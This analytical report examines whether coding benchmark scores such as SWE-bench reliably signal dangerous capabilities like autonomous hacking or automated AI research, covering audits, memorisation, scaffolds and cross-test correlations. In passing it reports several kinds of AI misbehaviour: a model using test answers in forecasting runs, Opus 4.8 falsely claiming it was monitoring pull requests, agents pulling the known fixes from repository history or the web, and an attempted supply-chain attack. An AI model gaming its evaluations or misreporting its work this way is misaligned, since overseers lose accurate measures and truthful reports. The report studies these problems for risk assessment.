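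To support the survey, Anthropic argued that its tests consisted of short, well-defined pieces of a researcher's work, whereas the job requires someone to stay on course for weeks, communicate with colleagues and judge what matters. It believed Opus 4.5 would fail at this. It added that the model had only just reached the limits of the tests. But it conceded that models with very effective scaffolds might not be far from the threshold, and that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached it.

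The argument is reasonable, since SWE-bench and the two research suites leave out most of what makes a long job difficult. But it makes the decision hard for outsiders to check, because only Anthropic can survey its staff about an unreleased model, while anyone with access to a model can rerun a benchmark. The participants knew the work well, but they were judging their own employer's product, and two hours is too short to see how a model behaves over weeks.

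The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is too permissive, because it requires research to run five times as fast, whereas Anthropic looks for a doubling. The post also criticizes OpenAI for certifying its own result and not defining terms such as "generational improvement". It proposes that development should stop when an independent body, using METR's measurements, finds that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person two months.

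The objection to self-certification applies equally to Anthropic's survey, but the objection about vague terms applies less because Anthropic asked a direct question and set its numerical limits beforehand. The proposed remedy would again make the decision depend on a test score, and the test would need much longer tasks than those in SWE-bench.

### How the coding test lost its role in 2026

Anthropic still used the hard subset as its checkpoint test for Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher on it than Claude Opus 4.6, although Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 more capable overall and Opus 4.6 led on the full SWE-bench Verified, by 80.8% to 79.6%. The differences are small, but they show that the hard subset was a poor guide to which of two leading models was more capable. Automated scores could also overstate a model's capability. Two of Sonnet 4.6's forecasting runs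 appeared to beat the limit for the AI-research threshold, but staff read the records and found that the model had used the test answers.

Anthropic said it was in a "gray zone" where it could not cleanly rule out that the model had reached the AI-research threshold. It decided to apply the protections for that threshold anyway, including a written case that the danger from a model pursuing harmful goals of its own was acceptably low. Anthropic had published such a case for Opus 4.6, and it extended three of the arguments to Sonnet 4.6. The new model was generally less capable, it showed a similarly low tendency to misbehave, and the same monitoring and security limited what it could do. These arguments covered the model's tendency and opportunity to cause harm as well as its ability, so the exact result of a coding test mattered less.

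In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably stronger model. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that it passed two of the three AI-research tests whose limits corresponded to about 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for automated research, and later summarised its reasons in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. The company had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, and the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers and engineers, especially the senior ones.

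Anthropic tracks the pace of progress with an index that combines the results of many tests into one number. According to a company statement quoted in a discussion of the same post, its best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months of extra progress. The index is similar to the one-factor model. If that model is right, a combination of many tests should be a better guide than any single coding score.

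By May, Anthropic had stopped reporting the automated AI-research tests for Opus 4.8, because recent models exceeded the highest human baselines on many of them. It placed Opus 4.8 at 155.5 on the index, between Claude Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. It had already judged that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, so it concluded that Opus 4.8 did not either. This reasoning works only if a model with a lower overall score isn't unusually good at the skill that matters. Anthropic also calculated the Opus 4.8 score from 11 tests, compared with 25 at earlier launches.

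Anthropic also published examples of Opus 4.8 failing at everyday research work, chosen from problems that staff had flagged in a sample of about 5,600 sessions. In one, a user asked the model to watch several pull requests and fix any automated tests that failed. The model repeatedly reported that it was watching them when its monitoring process had stopped or never started, and the user found failures that it had missed. After one correction, the model wrote itself a rule about monitoring, then broke it several times.

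SWE-bench would not detect such a fault, because it grades only the final patch. The examples are therefore useful evidence that a model can fix most GitHub issues and still be unreliable to work with. But a few selected failures don't show how often a model fails. Anthropic also acknowledged that the examples address only half of its question, since a model with serious weaknesses might still speed up research dramatically.

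In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 again reported automated research tests, but only to compare models. It listed five tests and left out the hard subset. Sonnet 5 scored below Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, on all five. Anthropic had already judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, so it cleared Sonnet 5 without a new staff survey or index score. The five tests did not all rank the models in the same order. Sonnet 5 scored below Opus 4.7 on four of them but above it on the compiler task, by 76.1% to 70.4%. Anthropic still reported results on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, but in the chapter on general capabilities, separately from its assessment of catastrophic risk.

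## Audits of the benchmarks: broken tests, memorised answers and scores near the maximum

In February 2026, while Anthropic was still using the hard subset as its checkpoint test, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. If the scores are read as a sign of danger, tests that reject correct solutions make a system look safer than it is, while answers memorised in training make it look more dangerous.

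### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and a second team checked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found that 59.4% of the tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for the most capable model or person.

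The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test so narrow that it accepted only one way of writing the fix. One example comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of a program. The task is to include the code's type information in those diagrams. The human fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name, although the name does not appear in the issue. A system could correct the diagrams and still fail, because the tests would crash before checking them. OpenAI had tried to remove such tasks in its 2024 screening.

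Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide, which means they checked for things the description left out. In one SymPy task, the original pull request fixed three separate issues with `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task describes only one issue, that the function omits zero as a root, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often made the requested fix but failed the tests for the other two issues. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

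The flawed 59.4% of the 138 tasks comes to 82, or 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark. The other 418 make up about 84%, so a system that scores higher than that must have solved some tasks the reviewers judged nearly impossible from the description. The number of flawed tasks could be higher, because OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 often failed.

Other estimates are lower. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, but cites its own earlier estimate that 5–10% of tasks contain errors. METR had maintainers review 31 patches, across 27 tasks, that had failed the tests. They found only one task in which the tests had rejected a valid patch. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the maintainers were judging particular patches, and a bad patch can fail a bad test. Their sample was also small and came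 from three projects. Still, if only 5% of tasks are flawed, a system could score up to 95% just by solving the sound ones.

If no system could pass the flawed tasks, they would lower every score and leave the order mostly unchanged, but they would make fixed thresholds harder to reach. Anthropic's checkpoint required a model to solve more than half of the 45 tasks in the hard subset. If 15 of those were unsolvable, to take an invented figure, a model would need to solve 23 of the other 30, or 77%, and the 21 tasks that Opus 4.5 solved would be 70% of the fair ones. Strong models fail difficult tasks most often, so the hard subset may well contain more than its share of the 82 flawed tasks. Broken tests could therefore partly explain why Opus 4.5 missed the coding threshold while exceeding most of the thresholds for AI research.

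### Answers that models remember

SWE-bench tasks come from public projects whose code many developers use to train models. OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, from Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to later work on the project, with a note that Django had perhaps added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

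To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the human fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to try different ways of drawing out details. Another model judged how much each answer revealed. When an answer revealed a lot, a further judge checked whether GPT-5 had given too much away in its questions.

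All three models had memorised some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a few words of its description. The fix was a condition that stops Django's login code early if the username or password is missing. Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed by a fix to the astronomy library Astropy, and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and fix, including line numbers, from only the task's identification number.

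These examples prove that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. A model that can recite a fix when questioned might have solved the task anyway, and the Django login fix is only two lines long. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen. But the published examples can't establish its broader conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software work and increasingly reflected exposure to the tasks during training.

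Inflated scores do little harm when a benchmark is used to rule out a capability, but they can distort rankings, because companies train on different data and some models will have memorised more than others. Flawed tests make this worse, since a model that has memorised a project's history can pass tests that nobody could pass by reasoning. Suppose one model has memorised enough to pass half of the 82 flawed tasks and another passes none of them, but each solves 90% of the other 418. They would score 83.4% and 75.2%. Memorisation alone would account for this eight-point gap, which is large enough to rank a model above one that is better at programming.

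### Mythos Preview's 93.9%

In April, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved 93.9% of SWE-bench Verified, or about 470 tasks, averaged over five trials. Even if all of its failures were among the 82 flawed tasks, it must have passed about 51 of them.

In the model's system card, Anthropic argued that memorisation did not explain the improvement over earlier models. It had a Claude model compare every patch with the human fix and estimate the probability that the patch came from memory. Signs of memorisation included copied code where other solutions existed, and comments that matched the original's distinctive wording. A simpler program searched for copied comments. If either method flagged any model's attempt at a task, Anthropic excluded that task for all the models and recalculated their scores.

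Anthropic repeated this with the filter at every level of strictness, and Mythos Preview kept a large lead throughout. Before filtering, it led Claude Opus 4.6 by 13.1 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified and 24.4 on SWE-Bench Pro. At Anthropic's reference level, the filter removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three benchmarks, and the lead shrank by at most 3.5 points. Mythos Preview's scores had also improved on private tests that were in nobody's training data.

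This is good evidence that most of the gain over Anthropic's earlier models was real, but it doesn't show whether memorisation inflated the score itself. Anthropic acknowledged signs of memorisation in all three benchmarks. When it put the suspect tasks back, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same, as one would expect if the new model had memorised some of the harder ones. The filter would probably also miss a model that remembered only a name such as `edit_only` and wrote the rest itself. Memory could therefore explain some of the 51 flawed tasks even if it accounts for little of the improvement. Skilled guesswork about what maintainers wanted could explain others, and OpenAI's reviewers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

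By June, scores on the benchmark were close to the maximum. R&D World (2026) lists a score of 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, which leaves fewer than 25 tasks unsolved. A later model could gain at most 4.5 points over Mythos 5, however much more capable it was. Saturation can therefore make a new system look closer to its predecessor, and so safer, than it is. It also leaves the leading systems' scores so close that memorised answers, flawed tests and luck can decide which comes first, though saturation doesn't reverse the order by itself.

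### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February. When it questioned models about the tasks, it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But top scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited this benchmark too.

In the audit described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The review by agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled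 on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

Some of the flaws were familiar, such as tests that demanded unstated details and descriptions that left out requirements. In other tasks, the description pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. Some tests also checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents considered it the main problem in 4.1%.

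Weak tests make a system look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is. They can also change rankings, because a half-finished fix earns the same credit as a complete one. Since weak tests raise scores, they have to be left out when estimating the highest score a system could fairly reach. That leaves about 170 unfairly hard tasks by the agents' count and about 180 by the engineers', which puts the limit at about 75–77%. The top score of 80.3% is above that, so here too the leading model passed tasks it should not have been able to pass from its instructions alone.

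OpenAI had a conflict of interest as an auditor. In June, Anthropic had the leading scores on SWE-Bench Pro, and R&D World puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 more than 20 points behind, at 58.6%. However, outsiders can inspect the public tasks, and OpenAI was retracting its own advice. Others also doubted the scores. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-Bench Pro, but warns that memorisation may have contributed.

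As a remedy, Ganhotra (2026) proposes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard publish, along with its scores, its audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, its checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaned set of tasks. The second score would be particularly useful in a risk assessment, because a model that scored 48% on all the hard tasks but 70% on the fair ones would call for a different decision than the 48% alone would suggest.

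### Fixes that pass the tests but not the maintainer

In both of its audits, OpenAI checked whether the tests were fair. In March 2026 METR published a study of whether project maintainers would accept code that passes them. METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and decided whether to merge each patch or request changes. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written it.

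Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes that the projects had once accepted, and they accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' merge rates were still about 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

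The reasons varied. Some patches were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 61 and 60 of the 95 tasks respectively, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality. A ranking based on acceptable code could therefore differ from one based on passing tests.

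METR cautioned that the result doesn't show a fundamental limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would usually read the maintainer's comments and revise the patch. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. METR didn't advise against using benchmarks to compare models. It found only weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than test scores.

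How much the gap matters for autonomous harm depends on the type of attack. A program written for theft doesn't need tidy code, so a patch rejected for its style may still reflect a dangerous level of skill. A patch that fails to fix the bug is a better reason to discount the score. Maintainers' standards matter most in a supply-chain attack like the one Mythos 5 attempted, in which a malicious change has to get past the person who runs the project. Test scores probably overstate a model's ability to do that on the first try, but an agent that can answer a reviewer's comments can try again.

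### Scaffolds

GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite depending on the scaffold, and the scaffold still affects the scores of newer models. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026 and retested important models, their scores rose significantly.

A weak scaffold makes a system look safer than it is, because an attacker can use a better one. OpenAI therefore advised risk assessors in 2024 to allow for improvements that outsiders might make to a model. Scaffolds can also reverse rankings. When CAIS tested models on SWE-Bench Pro with a common scaffold that offered only a command line, Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 56.7% to 50.5%. In the two companies' own figures, GPT-5.4 led by 57.7% to 53.4%. GPT-5.4 mini narrowly beat the smaller GPT-5.4 nano on the command line, but nano won when both used OpenAI's Codex tool.

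Testing every model with the same scaffold makes the comparison fairer, though the scaffold may suit some models better than others. Testing a model with its own company's scaffold comes closer to showing its best performance, which matters more for ruling out danger. SWE-bench's main leaderboard ranks many kinds of system together, and a separate list compares language models that are given only a command line.

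A scaffold can also give agents access to the answers. CAIS found that agents with an unrestricted command line could find the human fix in the project's stored history or download the repaired code from the internet. It hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, but warned that more capable models might find other routes. Where such routes remain, a model that looks for the answers gets a higher score than an equally skilled one that doesn't, and that score exaggerates its skill at repairing code. However, the ability to find unguarded answers is itself relevant to how dangerous a model is.

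### Sampling error

Even with perfect tests, the choice of tasks adds uncertainty, as it did for Anthropic's results on the hard subset. For a system that solves a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen tasks, the standard error is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

| Tasks | Score | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% | 1.8 points | about 76.5% to 83.5% |
| 500 | 95% | 1.0 point | about 93% to 97% |
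| 45 | 50% | 7.5 points | about 35% to 65% |

Averaging a model's results over several runs reduces the effect of luck in individual runs, but not the effect of the choice of tasks. The uncertainty about how well a model would do on other software is also larger than the table suggests, because nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django.

Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because both attempt the same tasks and only tasks that one of them solves and the other fails affect the difference. If, out of *n* tasks, the first model alone solves *a* and the second alone solves *b*, the difference is (*a* − *b*)/*n*, with a standard error of about √(*a* + *b*)/*n*. With 500 tasks, *a* = 25 and *b* = 15, the first model leads by 2 points, with a standard error of 1.3. With 45 tasks, *a* = 5 and *b* = 3, it leads by 4.4 points, with a standard error of 6.3,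 so chance could easily produce either lead.

Sampling error is as likely to make a system look safer as more dangerous. It can reverse the order of two systems with similar scores but rarely matters when one is far ahead. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.6's lead of 1.2 points over Sonnet 4.6 could be due to chance, but Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 was far too large for that.

### Newer benchmarks

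Some newer benchmarks try to fix these faults by having experts write the tasks. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes one from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers created tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. Grading combines tests with the maintainers' own criteria for code they would merge, which addresses the gap that METR measured. An early version had 150 tasks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

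Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, draws on more projects and adds tasks such as repairing security flaws. On average, its model solutions change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. A patch earns partial credit for meeting the maintainers' criteria but scores zero if it fails an essential one.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
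| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the best result in the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The harder version separates the six models in the table much better, with a gap between first and last of 21.6 points, up from 7.6. Five of the models kept their relative order, but SWE-2 fell from third place to last, which alone lowers the rank correlation between the two versions to 0.66. We can't tell from the scores alone whether SWE-2 was overfitted to the older tasks or weaker at larger jobs. Either way, a ranking that changes this much between two versions of one coding benchmark is weak evidence of how the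 same models would rank on hacking.

Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a September 2026 benchmark with much longer tasks. Agents get up to 20 hours for jobs such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language or training a weather-forecasting model. Some of the tasks are AI research, so the benchmark comes closer than SWE-bench to testing for one of the dangers that companies worry about. But it has only 34 tasks, and the standard error of a score can reach 8.6 points, which is larger than the standard error on the hard subset.

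## Comparisons across models: coding scores beside tests of dangerous skills

A flawed benchmark might still rank models correctly by danger, but few studies have compared many models' coding scores with their results on dangerous-capability tests. Far more have examined whether models that do well on one test also do well on others, and mostly they do. However, much of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones, and it is weaker among models released at about the same time.

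### The general factor in benchmark scores

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations among 15 benchmarks, each pair of which had at least five models in common. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch cites this as a reason to combine many scores into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Anthropic adapted to make its own index.

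Studies that look for a general factor reach a similar result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used results from July 2026 on 12 benchmarks, with complete scores for 96 configurations, each a model at one setting for how long it reasons. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, accounted for 79% of it.

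The size of the factor depends on which models and tests a study includes. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a more varied set of results with more gaps, and found that the first component captured only about half of the variation. Kearns describes an analysis of 29 models that found three factors, the largest of which accounted for a third of the variation the tests shared.

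SWE-bench Verified follows the general pattern, but not unusually closely. It has a weight of 0.23 in Epoch's first component, compared with 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. If hacking depended only on the ability that all these tests share, the science questions might be as good a warning sign as SWE-bench Verified's bug fixes.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. That figure may rest on as few as five models. HumanEval is also a poor test of current systems, since leading models score 95% or more and, according to *Vibe Coding*, most of the remaining errors come from faults in the dataset. Still, the result suggests that a general factor doesn't guarantee that any two particular tests will agree, and none of the 12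 benchmarks in Zhu's study tested hacking.

Zhu also tried to predict scores on each of four tests from results on the other 11, much as a risk assessor would like to predict hacking ability. The four tests covered professional work and tool use, and included Terminal-Bench, in which an agent completes tasks on a command line. A simple average of the other 11 tests accounted for 77% of the variation. Three separate factors raised this to 81%, although that advantage disappeared with some statistical methods. So general ability predicts practical skills quite well when it is measured with a broad set of tests. A single coding score is much narrower and would probably predict them less well.

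### SWE-bench and Cybench with the same scaffold

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison. They ran 17 models with one simple scaffold on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. They also used METR's results for eight models on RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research. They aimed to forecast scores on all three benchmarks from one measure of general ability.

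They first tried several such measures on 38 models and six ordinary benchmarks, always using earlier models to predict the scores of later ones. Predictions from the first principal component of the other benchmarks had a typical error of 6.8 percentage points. The error was 8.0 points for Elo ratings, which come from users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers, 10.2 for training compute, and 14.6 for release date. General ability therefore predicts scores considerably better than release date alone.

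For the three agent benchmarks, Pimpale and colleagues estimated future Elo ratings from release dates, then fitted an S-shaped curve relating Elo to the score on each benchmark. They made separate forecasts for a simple scaffold and for the best published scaffolds.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple scaffold | Forecast for January 2026, best scaffolds | Forecast date for 90%, best scaffolds |
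|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 |

The coding forecast was fairly good. The best published score was about 81% at the start of 2026, somewhat below the forecast, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9% in April. Hacking skill seems to have improved faster than expected. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were close to saturating its hacking tests, which include Cybench. The comparison is loose because Anthropic has scored these tests generously. In 2025, for example, it counted a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. But if hacking skill did outpace its forecast while coding stayed near its own, then a given coding score came to indicate more hacking skill than it did when Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves.

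In their forecasts, better scaffolds added 33 points on SWE-bench Verified but only 11 on Cybench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on Cybench to the much smaller effort that people had put into it. A model's published coding score may therefore be close to the best it can do, while its published hacking score is not.

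### Agreement among models of the same age

Most of these correlations mix models from different years. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between any two tests that cover a long period. METR's time-horizon results, for instance, range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025), two models that nearly any test would rank in the right order.

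Zhu tried to remove this effect by predicting each score from the model's release date and analysing the difference between the actual and predicted scores. The first factor's share of the common variation fell by 14.9 points, from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point fall, but it grew to 24.1 points when each model counted only once. Kearns had earlier adjusted for model size instead, which cut the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48.

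A short formula shows what such an adjustment does to a single pair of tests. If two tests correlate with each other at *r*, and each correlates with release date at *d*, the correlation between them among models of the same date is:

*r*′ = (*r* − *d*²) / (1 − *d*²)

Zhu's average correlation between tests is *r* = 0.79. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor, which implies a correlation (*d*) of roughly 0.63 between release date and scores on a typical test. Controlling for release date lowers the correlation between tests to about 0.65, and the chance that the better model on one test is also better on the other falls from 79% to 73%. The correlation would be lower still among the leading models, whose abilities cover a narrower range.

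The part that follows release dates still reflects real progress, and *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) acknowledges that a large and consistent gap on a benchmark is often reasonable evidence of a difference in capability. But that doesn't help a company choose between two models released around the same time.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 lists scores for six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all released within about five months: Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The table gives the rank correlation between their scores on SWE-bench Verified and on each of five other tests.

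| Test | What it asks for | Rank correlation with SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tasks on a command line | 0.77 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Visual puzzles with unfamiliar rules | 0.54 |
| GDPval-AA | Professional work | 0.49 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Exam questions written by specialists | 0.03 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | −0.09 |

Six models are too few for firm conclusions, since a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and none of these does. The six coding scores also lie between 76.2% and 80.9%, so their order depends partly on chance. Still, it makes sense that the coding ranking best predicts the ranking on command-line work, which is the closest of the five to hacking, and does not predict the ranking on science questions. In Epoch's data, which cover a longer period, even tests from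 different categories had a median correlation of 0.68.

A combined index can also hide large differences between models of the same age. On Epoch AI's index, Opus 4.6 scores 156 and GPT-5.2 scores 157. Yet GPT-5.2 solves 60% of a set of chess puzzles and Opus 4.6 solves 21%. On the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, GPT-5.2 scores 46% and Opus 4.6 scores 27%. Two models with similar index scores could differ as widely in hacking.

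Models can differ in this way even when they come from a single training run. Anthropic tests several snapshots of each model, taken at different points in training. It found that some Claude 4 snapshots did better on hacking or autonomy and others on biology and chemistry. Its risk assessments therefore combine the best results from all the snapshots, which is more cautious than relying on the snapshot with the best coding score.

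### Why the scores rise together

After general ability, the next pattern Epoch AI found in its data was one it called "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at operating computers and completing office tasks, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all made by Anthropic, and the five lowest, including GPT-5 and o4-mini, by OpenAI. The pattern was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents and suggests that a company's priorities affect which skills its models have.

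Epoch contrasts two explanations of the general factor. On the "deep" explanation, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. On the "contingent" explanation, coding, mathematics and other skills need separate work, but customers want all of them, so companies pay for progress on each. Epoch regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent explanation.

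The two explanations predict similar benchmark tables but have different consequences for safety. If the deep explanation is right, a company can't make its models much better at programming without also making them better at hacking, so a coding score is a natural warning sign. If the contingent one is right, coding scores could stop tracking hacking ability whenever a developer trained heavily for one skill and ignored the other.

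### Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7

System cards are useful here because one company tests several models on both coding and dangerous skills. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and compared them on some tests with Sonnet 3.7, released three months earlier. The SWE-bench Verified scores in the table come from Anthropic's launch announcement.

| Test | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 |
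|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 72.5% | 72.7% | 62.3% |
| Cybench | 22 of 39 | 22 of 39 | – |
| Attacks on websites | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 | – |
| Attacks on cryptography | 8 of 22 | 7 of 22 | – |
| Attacks on remote software | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 | – |
| Reverse engineering | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | – |
| Attacks on networks | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | – |
| Speeding up a low-level program | 73 times | 42 times | about 16 times |
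| Second AI-research suite | 0.355 | 0.365 | 0.440 |

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were equally good at fixing issues and solved the same number of Cybench challenges. But Opus 4 did better in all five categories of attack, which include the Cybench challenges and harder ones that Anthropic developed with outside experts. It led by only one or two challenges in each category. If the models were equally skilled and each category were a coin toss, one of them would lead in all five about one time in 16.

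The attacks on remote software require a model to find a flaw in a program running on another machine and use it to gain control. Anthropic considers these challenges effective for ruling out danger, because a model that can't do them is unlikely to carry out an attack alone. So the two models differed most on a test that matters for risk, and neither their coding scores nor their Cybench results indicated that difference.

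Anthropic also released Opus 4 under a stricter safety standard (ASL-3) than Sonnet 4 (ASL-2), because it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. That danger is different from autonomous harm, but the two models are still a clear example of systems with the same coding score and different risks.

Neither model was consistently better at AI research. Opus 4 was well ahead at speeding up programs and at training a simulated four-legged robot. Sonnet 4 was better at building a scaffold for a weaker model, and it scored 17.1% on the advanced tests of a compiler, compared with 9.4% for Opus 4.

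On the second AI-research suite, both new models did worse than Sonnet 3.7, although they scored about 10 points higher on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic was still investigating, but suggested that its prompts and settings might explain some of the gap, because it had tuned them mainly for Sonnet 3.7. If so, the older model was not necessarily a better researcher, and the setup of a dangerous-capability test can reverse the order of two models even when one has a clear lead in coding. A disagreement between the two kinds of test would then not always be due to a flaw in the coding benchmark.

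### Claude Opus 5 and the jump in exploits

A comparison from July 2026 shows both the strength and the weakness of coding scores. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent security flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch for the flaw, and must build a program that exploits it. In a sense this reverses SWE-bench, where the model must write the patch. The benchmark awards credit for 16 capabilities, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker wants. The model tries to exploit each flaw several times, with and without messages urging it to continue.

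The table also includes SWE-bench Verified scores that *Vibe Coding* and R&D World reported for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88.6% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| ProgramBench, first session | 80% | 83% | 84% |
| ExploitBench, average capabilities out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |

In ProgramBench, a model rebuilds a whole program from its documentation and a compiled copy.

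Coding scores correctly rank Opus 4.8 below the other two models. Anthropic states that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks and attributes the improvement to general progress. This is good evidence that coding and hacking skills can improve together without special training, as the argument from general ability predicts.

But the coding scores don't indicate the size of the change. A gain of about seven points on SWE-bench Verified, or 10 on SWE-Bench Pro, accompanied a rise from 2 complete exploits to 99. One reason is that an exploit fails if any necessary step fails, so moderate progress on each step can greatly increase the overall success rate. If an attack takes 10 independent steps, raising the success rate on each step from 70% to 90% raises the success rate for the whole attack from about 3% to 35%.

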